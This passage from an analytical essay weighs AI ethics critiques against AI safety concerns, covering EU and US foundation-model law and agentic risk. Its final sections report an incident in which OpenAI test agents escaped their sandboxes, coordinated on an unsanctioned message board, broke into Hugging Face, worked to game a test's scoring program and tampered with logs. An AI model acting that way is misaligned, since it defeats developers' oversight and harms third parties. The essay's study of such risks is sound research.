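Hanna and Bender do not mention goals, so the two steps about goals are a guess at what connects the rest of the argument. Without steps like these, the claim about understanding does not support the conclusion that the danger is a fantasy.

The claim that models cannot understand or reason is disputed. The Magic 8 Ball comparison is poor because a language model's output depends closely on the prompt, whereas the toy's answer has nothing to do with the question. Hanna and Bender made a better objection when they pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check its claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, because the company would not describe the data. Experiments on smaller models, such as one that learned to track an Othello board, have since avoided this problem, but they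 have not settled what GPT-4 could do.

Even if they are right, a system could still do harm by pursuing a goal or slip out of its maker's control. A reader commenting on Marcus's post *The Open Letter Controversy* brought up the Morris worm, a program that Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988 and that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. The code was unremarkable and understood nothing, yet Morris lost control of it, and people rightly blamed him. The worm made no plans, so it is an example of lost control without strategy. Deep Blue is an example of strategy without understanding, as are the bargaining programs that learned to deceive because deception got them better results.

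A system that cannot reason is unlikely to be competent enough to outwit the people who supervise it, which is a good reason to discount some of the more dramatic scenarios. But competence differs between models and changes with each release, so this is reassuring only as long as the evidence for it still holds, as Bowman had warned his colleagues in 2021.

The hospital agent was working towards a goal that people gave it. A defender might say that language models only have goals of this kind. That may make the fear of a chatbot that wakes up and hates us a fiction, but it doesn't rule out cases like the hospital agent's.

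### Whether a profitable fear is a false one

The idea that warnings are a form of advertising has spread well beyond the parrot paper's authors. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) looks at system cards, the documents in which companies voluntarily describe a new model's training and failures. People retell frightening episodes from these cards like ghost stories, which the magazine calls perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy". GPT-4's system card included one such story but left out the prompts and interventions of the people involved. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes companies' warnings as "fear, uncertainty and doubt", and cites as one example Anthropic's June 2026 statement that the world should have the option to slow down or pause.

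A profit motive like this affects only how much a warning counts as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI could escape control, and a company then warns her about it. If the company would have issued the warning whether or not the danger was real, her estimate should stay at 10%. If she thinks the company would have issued it with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, her estimate should rise to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. The profit motive can make the warning worthless as evidence, but the warning should lower her estimate only if companies are more likely to issue one when the danger isn't real than when it is.

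Some of the people giving the warning also have nothing to sell. In May 2023 more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) names among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies profit from AI, and Hinton, who had left Google to speak more freely. The marketing explanation fits Altman and Hassabis better than it fits Hinton. It also fits the March 2023 letter poorly, since the signatories asked companies to stop making their next product. Some people suspected that Elon Musk, who signed the letter and whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, wanted to hold back a competitor. Tegmark called this "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no part in the drafting.

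So the marketing argument is a good reason to distrust a company's account of its own product and to ask what a system card leaves out, but it is no reason to think that control is easy.

### The case for present harms

The ethics researchers' case is stronger without the claim that the danger is fictional. Bender (2026), an encyclopaedia article in *Artificial Intelligence*, develops the part about responsibility. It draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who explained in 1996 why it is hard to hold anyone to account for what software does. Many people help build and use it, licences deny liability, everyone treats bugs as normal, and the computer is easy to blame. Describing the software as a mind makes all of these problems worse.

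Bender gives the example of Albania, where the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders, to prevent corruption. Her objection does not depend on what Diella understands. If awarding a tender requires no judgement, she argues, officials could automate it with ordinary software. If it does require judgement, which she thinks far more likely, they are avoiding a duty that voters gave them and replacing their own judgement with a lottery at best.

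Hanna and Bender also argue that talk of an AI apocalypse draws attention away from present harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. They complain that the "toothless" voluntary promises the White House got from AI companies in the summer of 2023 hinted at an apocalypse rather than addressing these harms. Legislators have limited time, and a company may prefer discussing a hypothetical disaster to discussing how it pays its workers. An editorial in the journal *Nature* similarly urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to that editorial.

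Marcus replied to the demand for a ranking by writing that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, yet nobody concludes that doctors should ignore sepsis. The analogy fits societies, which can do many things at once, better than it fits a regulator with a dozen staff, who have to choose. Until recently, hardly anyone had collected evidence on whether talk of catastrophe makes regulators choose badly.

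### A test of the distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments on whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they recruited 10,800 people online: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, on either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

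Participants then rated whether AI could cause catastrophes, immediate harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter. If talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, those who had read about catastrophe should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences that Hoes and Gilardi report. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

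| Rating of immediate harms | Survey | Scale | Effect of reading about catastrophe | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI could cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI could cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likely within ten years | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likely within ten years | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
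| Size of impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Size of impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the February result is statistically significant by the usual standard, and it is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe, raising their rating of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. But in June, the survey for which Hoes and Gilardi show average ratings, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

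The drop of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction. It narrowly missed the threshold, and someone who had predicted distraction could reasonably take it seriously. But it did not appear again in June, in a larger sample. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title suggests.

Hanna and Bender's complaint was mainly about regulators, money and years of press coverage, but the experiments also measured only what members of the public thought minutes after reading five headlines. A study of how legislators spend committee time, before and after the letter, would test this complaint more directly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis published a few months before these results, concluded that the distraction argument lacked empirical support. That still seems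 right, but the support may be missing because nobody has looked for it.

### Positions in late 2026

The argument has changed little. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, and Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". Coxon also rejected the charge that such warnings are a sales tactic, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone.

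Prospect's essayist half accepts this, suggesting that the industry's leaders have told the story of their own genius for so long that they now seem to believe it. If they do, they are not simply selling, and the question becomes whether their belief is justified. The critics have a fair complaint here, since Hubinger's figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Bender has also objected that journalists greet such figures from insiders with awe while labelling critics as sceptics.

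Bender and Gebru have kept to their position. On a November podcast, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru discussed whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize resources and power. When Anthropic's shares began trading later that month, Bender told KIRO 7 that regulators should attend to harms to the environment, labour, education and health care (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026).

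Gebru and Bender also address the year's incidents in which companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. In *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, the Turkish translation of an article they wrote for MIT Technology Review, they cite security experts who blame OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions more than any runaway model. Gebru and Bender add that claims of an imminent superintelligence come from transhumanism and eugenics, not from sound science. The charge of negligence may well be correct, but it is compatible with the safety researchers' explanation, because a company can be negligent by failing to contain a system that finds its own way to a goal.

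Bender said in El Español that lawmakers would be mistaken to treat AI as a thinking machine and should regulate companies, not the actions of the technology. Most of what safety researchers want from the law would regulate companies. For example, a limit on the permissions a hospital may give its appointment agent regulates the hospital. But to write that limit well, lawmakers would have to ask why a program takes the steps it does, which Bender's preferred wording obscures.

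## Foundation models in European and American law

The main laws on advanced AI put their duties on companies, as Bender wants, and identify those companies by the term "foundation model" or a successor to it. Lawmakers in both Brussels and California require a model's maker to assess agentic risk, though they could easily have left it out, because the term they borrowed suggests an unfinished base to which somebody else later adds the goals. It is less clear that such rules can deal with an actual agent.

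### From "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four months before the Stanford report. Its draft sorted AI systems by intended use, which suited a program for screening job applicants better than a model with thousands of uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding foundation models, defined as AI models "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The definition did not mention goals. A draft recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles), quoted by the law firm Fieldfisher, gave as a reason for the addition that each model "can be reused in countless downstream AI or general purpose AI systems". The Stanford report had made the same point about homogenization.

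The final Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted a year later, uses "general-purpose AI model" instead. Recital 97 describes a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of other systems. Bommasani and colleagues had rejected almost the same name because it suggested a finished product. The definition also came closer to describing a finished product, since the Parliament's model could be adapted to many tasks and the Act's model can already perform them.

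The recital also separates models from AI systems. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The definition of a general-purpose model mentions neither autonomy nor objectives. On these definitions alone, objectives belong to the systems built on a model. The word "implicit" is useful, though, because it covers systems whose aims nobody wrote down.

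### Loss of control as a systemic risk

Goals reappear in the rules for models under the category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as large-scale harms from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Its two examples are easier development of chemical or biological weapons and "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models". The second example paraphrases recital 110, which also says that a model's autonomy and access to tools affect the risk, and mentions models that copy themselves.

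Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that class it as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on decimal numbers). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a company whose model is above it can object by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk. The threshold is a rough proxy for ability and doesn't measure whether a model pursues goals. Companies with models in this category must, among other duties, evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

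The Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, says much more about goals. It makes loss of control one of four risks that signatories with such models must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The sources it lists include deception, resistance to having goals changed, and power-seeking. Companies must also consider what a model can do, what it tends to do, and which tools it has. This is close to the argument Bengio and colleagues make about agents, though the Code is about suppliers of models.

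The same Code also requires companies to make people responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment under which each company must allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* raised the concern that talk of machine agency would let developers escape responsibility. The Code requires companies both to consider whether their models seek power and to decide who is responsible for the result.

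The idea of shared infrastructure helped bring agentic risk into European law by giving legislators a single supplier on whom to place the duty. The concern itself came from elsewhere. The Parliament's definition described shared infrastructure but did not mention control, and recital 110 attributes the concern to "international approaches" to AI risk.

### The American definitions

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), added the military term "dual-use" to Stanford's "foundation model". It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one "trained on broad data" that "generally uses self-supervision", phrases that nearly repeat the Stanford definition. The model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, apply across many contexts, and perform well,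 or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The third example could mean a model that deceives its overseers or a person who uses a model to hide from the authorities. The next sentence favours the second reading, since it covers models even if they have safeguards to stop "users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities". But the order also required companies to report any tests of "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", which concerns what a model might do itself. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) called all three dangers "somewhat speculative",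 and added that the best models already showed early signs of such abilities.

The order's definition of AI, taken from an earlier statute, is a poorer fit for agentic risk. It covers systems that work towards "human-defined objectives", while the worry is about objectives that no human defined. The definition probably wouldn't have excluded many systems in practice, since even the hospital agent got its objective from people.

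Until the government wrote better criteria, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. They also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at that theoretical maximum, such a cluster would pass the European threshold in about 28 hours and the American one in about 11.6 days.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. His own order of June 2026 refers to a "covered frontier model" but doesn't define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The order told agencies to decide by August which models the term covers, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. It also asked companies to volunteer their models for a 30-day review before sharing them with other trusted partners.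 The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety to security against attacks. Evading human control is no longer a criterion, although a test of hacking ability would give some evidence of whether an agent could break out of its confinement.

California's *SB 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This is almost word for word the definition that the European Parliament proposed and the final AI Act dropped. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Latham & Watkins, 2025), including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

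Of these texts, SB 53 has the clearest wording on agentic risk. It defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Such incidents include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This wording meant the drafters did not have to decide whether a machine can intend a crime, much as Kenton and colleagues had defined deception without intent.

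Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers must explain how they manage the dangers of using models internally, including models that circumvent oversight. These provisions apply before a model is sold. The thresholds are high, however, and an agent that broke into a company and caused a few million dollars of damage would fall far short of them.

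### Agents that escape before anyone sells them

The main objection to the European rules is that they regulate products. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who calls the AI Act "product legislation" built on concepts such as "placing on the market". Under Recital 97, the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market. But OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Gori sees no consensus on how the regulators' powers apply to such models.

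The Commission told Soares that companies must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a narrower answer from an unnamed Commission official, who said that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face.

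The difference matters because a duty to prevent loss of control is meant to apply before the escape. The Commission's broader answer is persuasive for a model that the company later sells, since recital 97 preserves the duty to comply in that case, but weaker for one that the company tests, loses control of and never releases. The regulators' strongest powers, restricting a model's sale or recalling it, also do nothing about a model that isn't on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators might demand specific precautions, such as no internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

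Enforcement is at an early stage. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026). In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about security, outside testing and monitoring. According to Soares, EU officials have admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

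In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Uuk (2026) reports in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described requests for information as the first step and investigations as a possibility, though some of the press called the questions an investigation.

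Virkkunen also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is more serious than the dispute over testing, because a law that makes the supplier report on its model relies on the supplier watching it. Uuk describes an open letter, whose supporters include Stuart Russell, that asks the EU to build its own capacity to check companies' claims.

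### Agents built on someone else's model

The rules for models also leave a gap downstream. One company might supply the model for the hospital's appointment agent while a second builds the software around it. The first company has the duties about loss of control. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the second would take on the obligations for a modified model roughly when its changes used more than a third of the original training computation. Connecting a model to a server uses no training computation, so the step that creates the agent doesn't trigger those obligations.

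The second company has still supplied an AI system. The EU's AI Office oversees systems whose supplier also made the underlying model, and national authorities oversee most others, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The strict duties for "high-risk" systems start only in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and in August 2028 for products such as medical devices. An agent that manages appointments online probably belongs to neither group.

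Defenders of model rules can answer that the first company is best placed to find out whether the model tends to resist interference. If that tendency survives adaptation, a check by that company protects every hospital at once, and the Code does require the company to consider tools. This is a good answer about the model's tendencies, but it doesn't settle who should limit the agent's permissions on a particular server, which the first company may never see.

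The EU has started to write rules for agents themselves in one narrow area. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which covers software that makes contracts for consumers. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would choose whether to approve every purchase, only some, or none. The proposal treats an agent acting on a consumer's instructions as acting for the consumer. This turns the tool view into a legal rule, which works well when an agent buys what its owner asked for but leaves open who is responsible for an action that nobody instructed.

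Existing law on defective products may have to settle who is liable for escaped agents. Gori points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. That would nearly always be true of an escaped agent, so he asks whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape.

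## Language-model agents from 2023 to 2026 and what the two framings made of them

The parrot paper contains almost nothing about software that acts on its own, but other AI ethics researchers soon took up the subject. In 2023, Chan and colleagues presented work on increasingly agentic systems at FAccT, the fairness and accountability conference where Bender and colleagues had presented the parrot paper two years earlier.

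### Agency as a subject for AI ethics

Chan and colleagues appealed to a principle their audience already held, that researchers should anticipate harms as well as document them. They expected companies to build systems with more agency because such systems would make money and few laws restricted them. They thought many of the harms would be slow and spread over many people, and that marginalised groups would often bear them.

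Suppose a welfare office gives an agent the goal of reducing overpayments and lets it decide whom to investigate. If the agent learns that people without a settled address rarely appeal, it may concentrate on them for years without any single decision looking like a scandal. The agent has two of the four features of agency, since nobody told it how to reduce overpayments and no official stands between its decisions and the people they affect. Ethics researchers would recognise the victims, and safety researchers the badly chosen objective. Chan and colleagues used the word "agency" to stress that people do not fully control such systems.

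Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrot paper, went further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper with Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli. All four worked at Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into the company the following year. The paper argues that the risk to people rises as users hand over control, and it ranks systems by how much the model's output determines what the software does next. The table's examples are for an imagined hospital.

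| Level | What the model's output determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Drafts a reminder letter for a clerk to send |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends a patient's message to bookings or to billing |
| Tool caller | Which functions the program runs, and with what inputs | Looks up free slots at a particular clinic |
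| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues, and with which step | Keeps rebooking until every patient has a slot |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the program then runs | Writes and runs a program that reorganises the booking system |

LaMDA had already reached the fourth level in 2022, because its output determined whether it searched again. Mitchell and colleagues want developers not to build systems at the fifth. Their argument depends more on the value of having people who can notice a mistake than on a theory of machine goals. In 1980, for example, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming, and officers averted a disaster by checking other warning systems.

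A weakness of the scale is that it ignores external limits on the software. Many coding assistants write and run code, so they belong at the top level, but some ask the user's permission first and others run in a sandbox, a part of a computer isolated from the rest. An agent in a working sandbox may well be safer than a multi-step agent with access to a bank account. But if the sandbox fails, the scale is a good guide to how much could go wrong.

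### From a parrot to a flock

Mitchell returned to the metaphor in March 2026 in a post titled *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*. She distinguishes language models, which the phrase described, from the larger systems people call AI, which contain a language model among other parts. She still defends the phrase as a name for the mistake of concluding that a model is intelligent because its language is fluent.

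Bender made a similar distinction two months later when she wrote that the paper had never applied the phrase to "AI". If the phrase applies only to the model, it implies nothing about an agent, which is a model with software and permissions around it. Someone who dismisses an agent as "just a stochastic parrot" is therefore applying the phrase more broadly than two of its authors do.

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on technology, tried to extend the parrot metaphor to agents in a February 2026 article, *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*. He describes agentic systems as "a stochastic flock", parrots stacked so that their outputs feed one another. He accepts that such systems can write code and keep rewriting it until it works, but he worries about what happens when people rely on that code. For example, a town might use a generated program to schedule rubbish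 collection and find that it sends every request to a spreadsheet that it deletes each night.

Salvaggio's critique doesn't depend on the systems being useless. He argues that software that didn't work wouldn't threaten anyone's job, so critics who say it doesn't work undermine their own case. Bowman made much the same argument to his colleagues in 2021. Salvaggio also compares the flock to high-frequency trading algorithms. The comparison may suit agentic risk better than he intended, because a trading algorithm can do damage without understanding the companies it trades. He concludes, though, that safety frameworks should address design decisions, not a model's "intelligence".

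A few months later Salvaggio stopped using the parrot to describe agents. In *On Flocks*, a post on his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, he explains that he had defended the phrase to a room of people who design agents in San Francisco and realised that many people stop listening when they hear it. Mitchell's post had also made him doubt that the phrase could be extended to agents. Bender replied on Bluesky that the phrase had become a shibboleth partly because of misogyny, since women wrote the paper, and asked him to consider the privilege that let him walk away from it. Salvaggio agreed about the misogyny. When Bender read his article, she objected to its first sentence, "AI technology is advancing", and asked what he meant by "AI" and how he was measuring the advance.

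*On Flocks* also gives some evidence on whether the parrot idea encouraged people to dismiss what AI can do. Salvaggio was replying to an essay by Dan Kagan-Kans, who claimed in late 2025 that much of the intellectual left had adopted the idea as its baseline and so treated questions about AI's present and future abilities as settled. Salvaggio calls this a straw man because serious critics never relied on AI being useless, but he admits that it "is not from nowhere", since he has met people online who do argue that way. His defence fits the parrot paper's arguments about cost and data better than it fits the octopus paper, which had predicted that language models would fail at arithmetic.

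Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, complain that critics either use the parrot metaphor to dismiss language models or soften their critique each time the models improve. They want critics to ask what kind of work the models do and at whose expense.

The dismissive use survives in arguments about agents. A writer for the LPE Project, which covers law and political economy, argues that AI agents are "simply LLMs that have been linked together" or connected to other applications, and that linking them tends to repeat and amplify their errors. On this view, fears of extinction and mass unemployment are speculative. The description is accurate, but "simply" understates the effect of these connections. Connecting a model to other applications gives it something to act on, and links between agents can amplify a successful trick as well as an error.

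### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also see AI as a tool, but they address loss of control more fully than the stochastic parrots framing does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. These technologies changed almost everything, but slowly, because organisations and laws had to change with them. Narayanan and Kapoor mean "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They think people can and should keep AI under control, and that this doesn't require drastic laws or a technical breakthrough.

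In Bostrom's famous example, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that a system could pursue the wrong objective, but they argue that nobody would give a system that much power unless it had already done well with less. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

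Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend controls that work regardless of the system's goals. Many come from security engineering, such as giving software only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, and adding circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. With such limits, for example, the hospital's appointment agent would not have had the power to change an engineer's permissions. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, so they would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict who can build powerful models.

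The main objection to this argument is that a system might behave well while it has little power because it is being watched. Safety researchers have worried about this for years, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. That may be right, but their argument then depends on tests that a capable model can't recognise, and nobody has shown that developers can keep producing such tests.

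A second objection is about speed. The AI Futures Project, which had published a scenario in which AI systems escape human control within a few years, replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that people were already adopting AI without waiting for their institutions, and that there was no good reason to expect progress to stall near human ability. Branwen's older argument about competition supports this objection, since a company that tests an agent patiently on small jobs may lose to one that doesn't.

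In a joint essay published in November 2025, the two camps agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, and that a system as good as people at practically everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is less reassuring than the slogan "normal technology" suggests, because they call for building controls and don't claim that the controls already exist.

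### Language models as a cultural technology

In March 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans published *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* in *Science*. They think it is a mistake to debate whether large models are, or will become, intelligent agents. In their view, a model is a way for people to use what other people have already worked out, like writing, print and internet search.

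Farrell and colleagues also compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which summarise more information than any one person could hold. The price of wheat summarises what thousands of farmers and bakers know about harvests and demand. A government category such as "unemployed" turns millions of different lives into one number. Such summaries are useful, but they lose detail and give power to whoever controls them. Farrell and colleagues expect the same of large models.

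Recombination counts for more in this view than in the stochastic parrot framing, because a new arrangement of existing knowledge can be very valuable. But Gopnik still sees a limit. In earlier work, she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and language models to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People usually associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. The models did worse than people at picking the object that would work, which Gopnik and her colleagues took as a sign that imitating human knowledge is different from discovering something new.

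Farrell and colleagues say little about loss of control because they think people who fear it have misunderstood what a large model is. One reply is that their account fits pretraining better than the training that now follows it. A model that developers reward for completing tasks learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from human writing.

The comparison with bureaucracies is also less reassuring than it looks, because a bureaucracy has no mind and can still produce results that nobody wanted. A health service that has to shorten its waiting list may remove patients from the list without treating them, which is the same failure as the hospital agent's. Farrell and Shalizi had come close to saying this in a 2023 essay for The Economist, which described markets and bureaucracies as monsters that people have long lived with. So someone can reject the idea of machine minds entirely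 and still worry about systems that pursue results no one chose. Controls on markets and bureaucracies, such as courts and elections, took a long time to build and often fail.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on hacking tasks, with their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI acknowledged that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

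OpenAI then let in three outside investigators for a total of six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which studies what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted.

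Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, writes that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work in isolation in separate sandboxes, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026) reports that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least one agent identified another's activity as malicious and took no part.

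The agents' apparent motive became clearer over time. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The investigators later came to a different view. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they thought the agents were trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

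This fits Greenblatt's account of the week. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days working to get the scoring program to accept the cheated results. They also tried to tamper with logs. Looking up answers is a shortcut through the task, but an agent that studies the scorer has turned from the task to the way people measure it. This is reward hacking, which safety researchers had predicted long before language models could carry out anything like the July attack.

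### Negligence

There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI was careless. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that this behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

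Gebru and Bender gave this reading in September, in the article that cites security experts on OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions. That month the German technology magazine t3n (2026) reported their warning against breathless hype about superintelligence. On 17 September Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, described an industry subculture that believes it is building a "machine god", and accused policymakers of falling for a story that serves big technology companies. They recommended another article by Salvaggio, *Models Don't Go Rogue*, because it "dispels the idea" that OpenAI's models had escaped containment.

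They also quoted a line from *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna's 2025 book, which calls the evidence for the catastrophes people warn of thin or even nonexistent. The line predates the break-in, so repeating it implied that the break-in had not changed their minds. They may have good reasons, since an attack on one company is far from a catastrophe. But their argument would have been stronger if they had explained how the July evidence fits a judgement they made before it existed.

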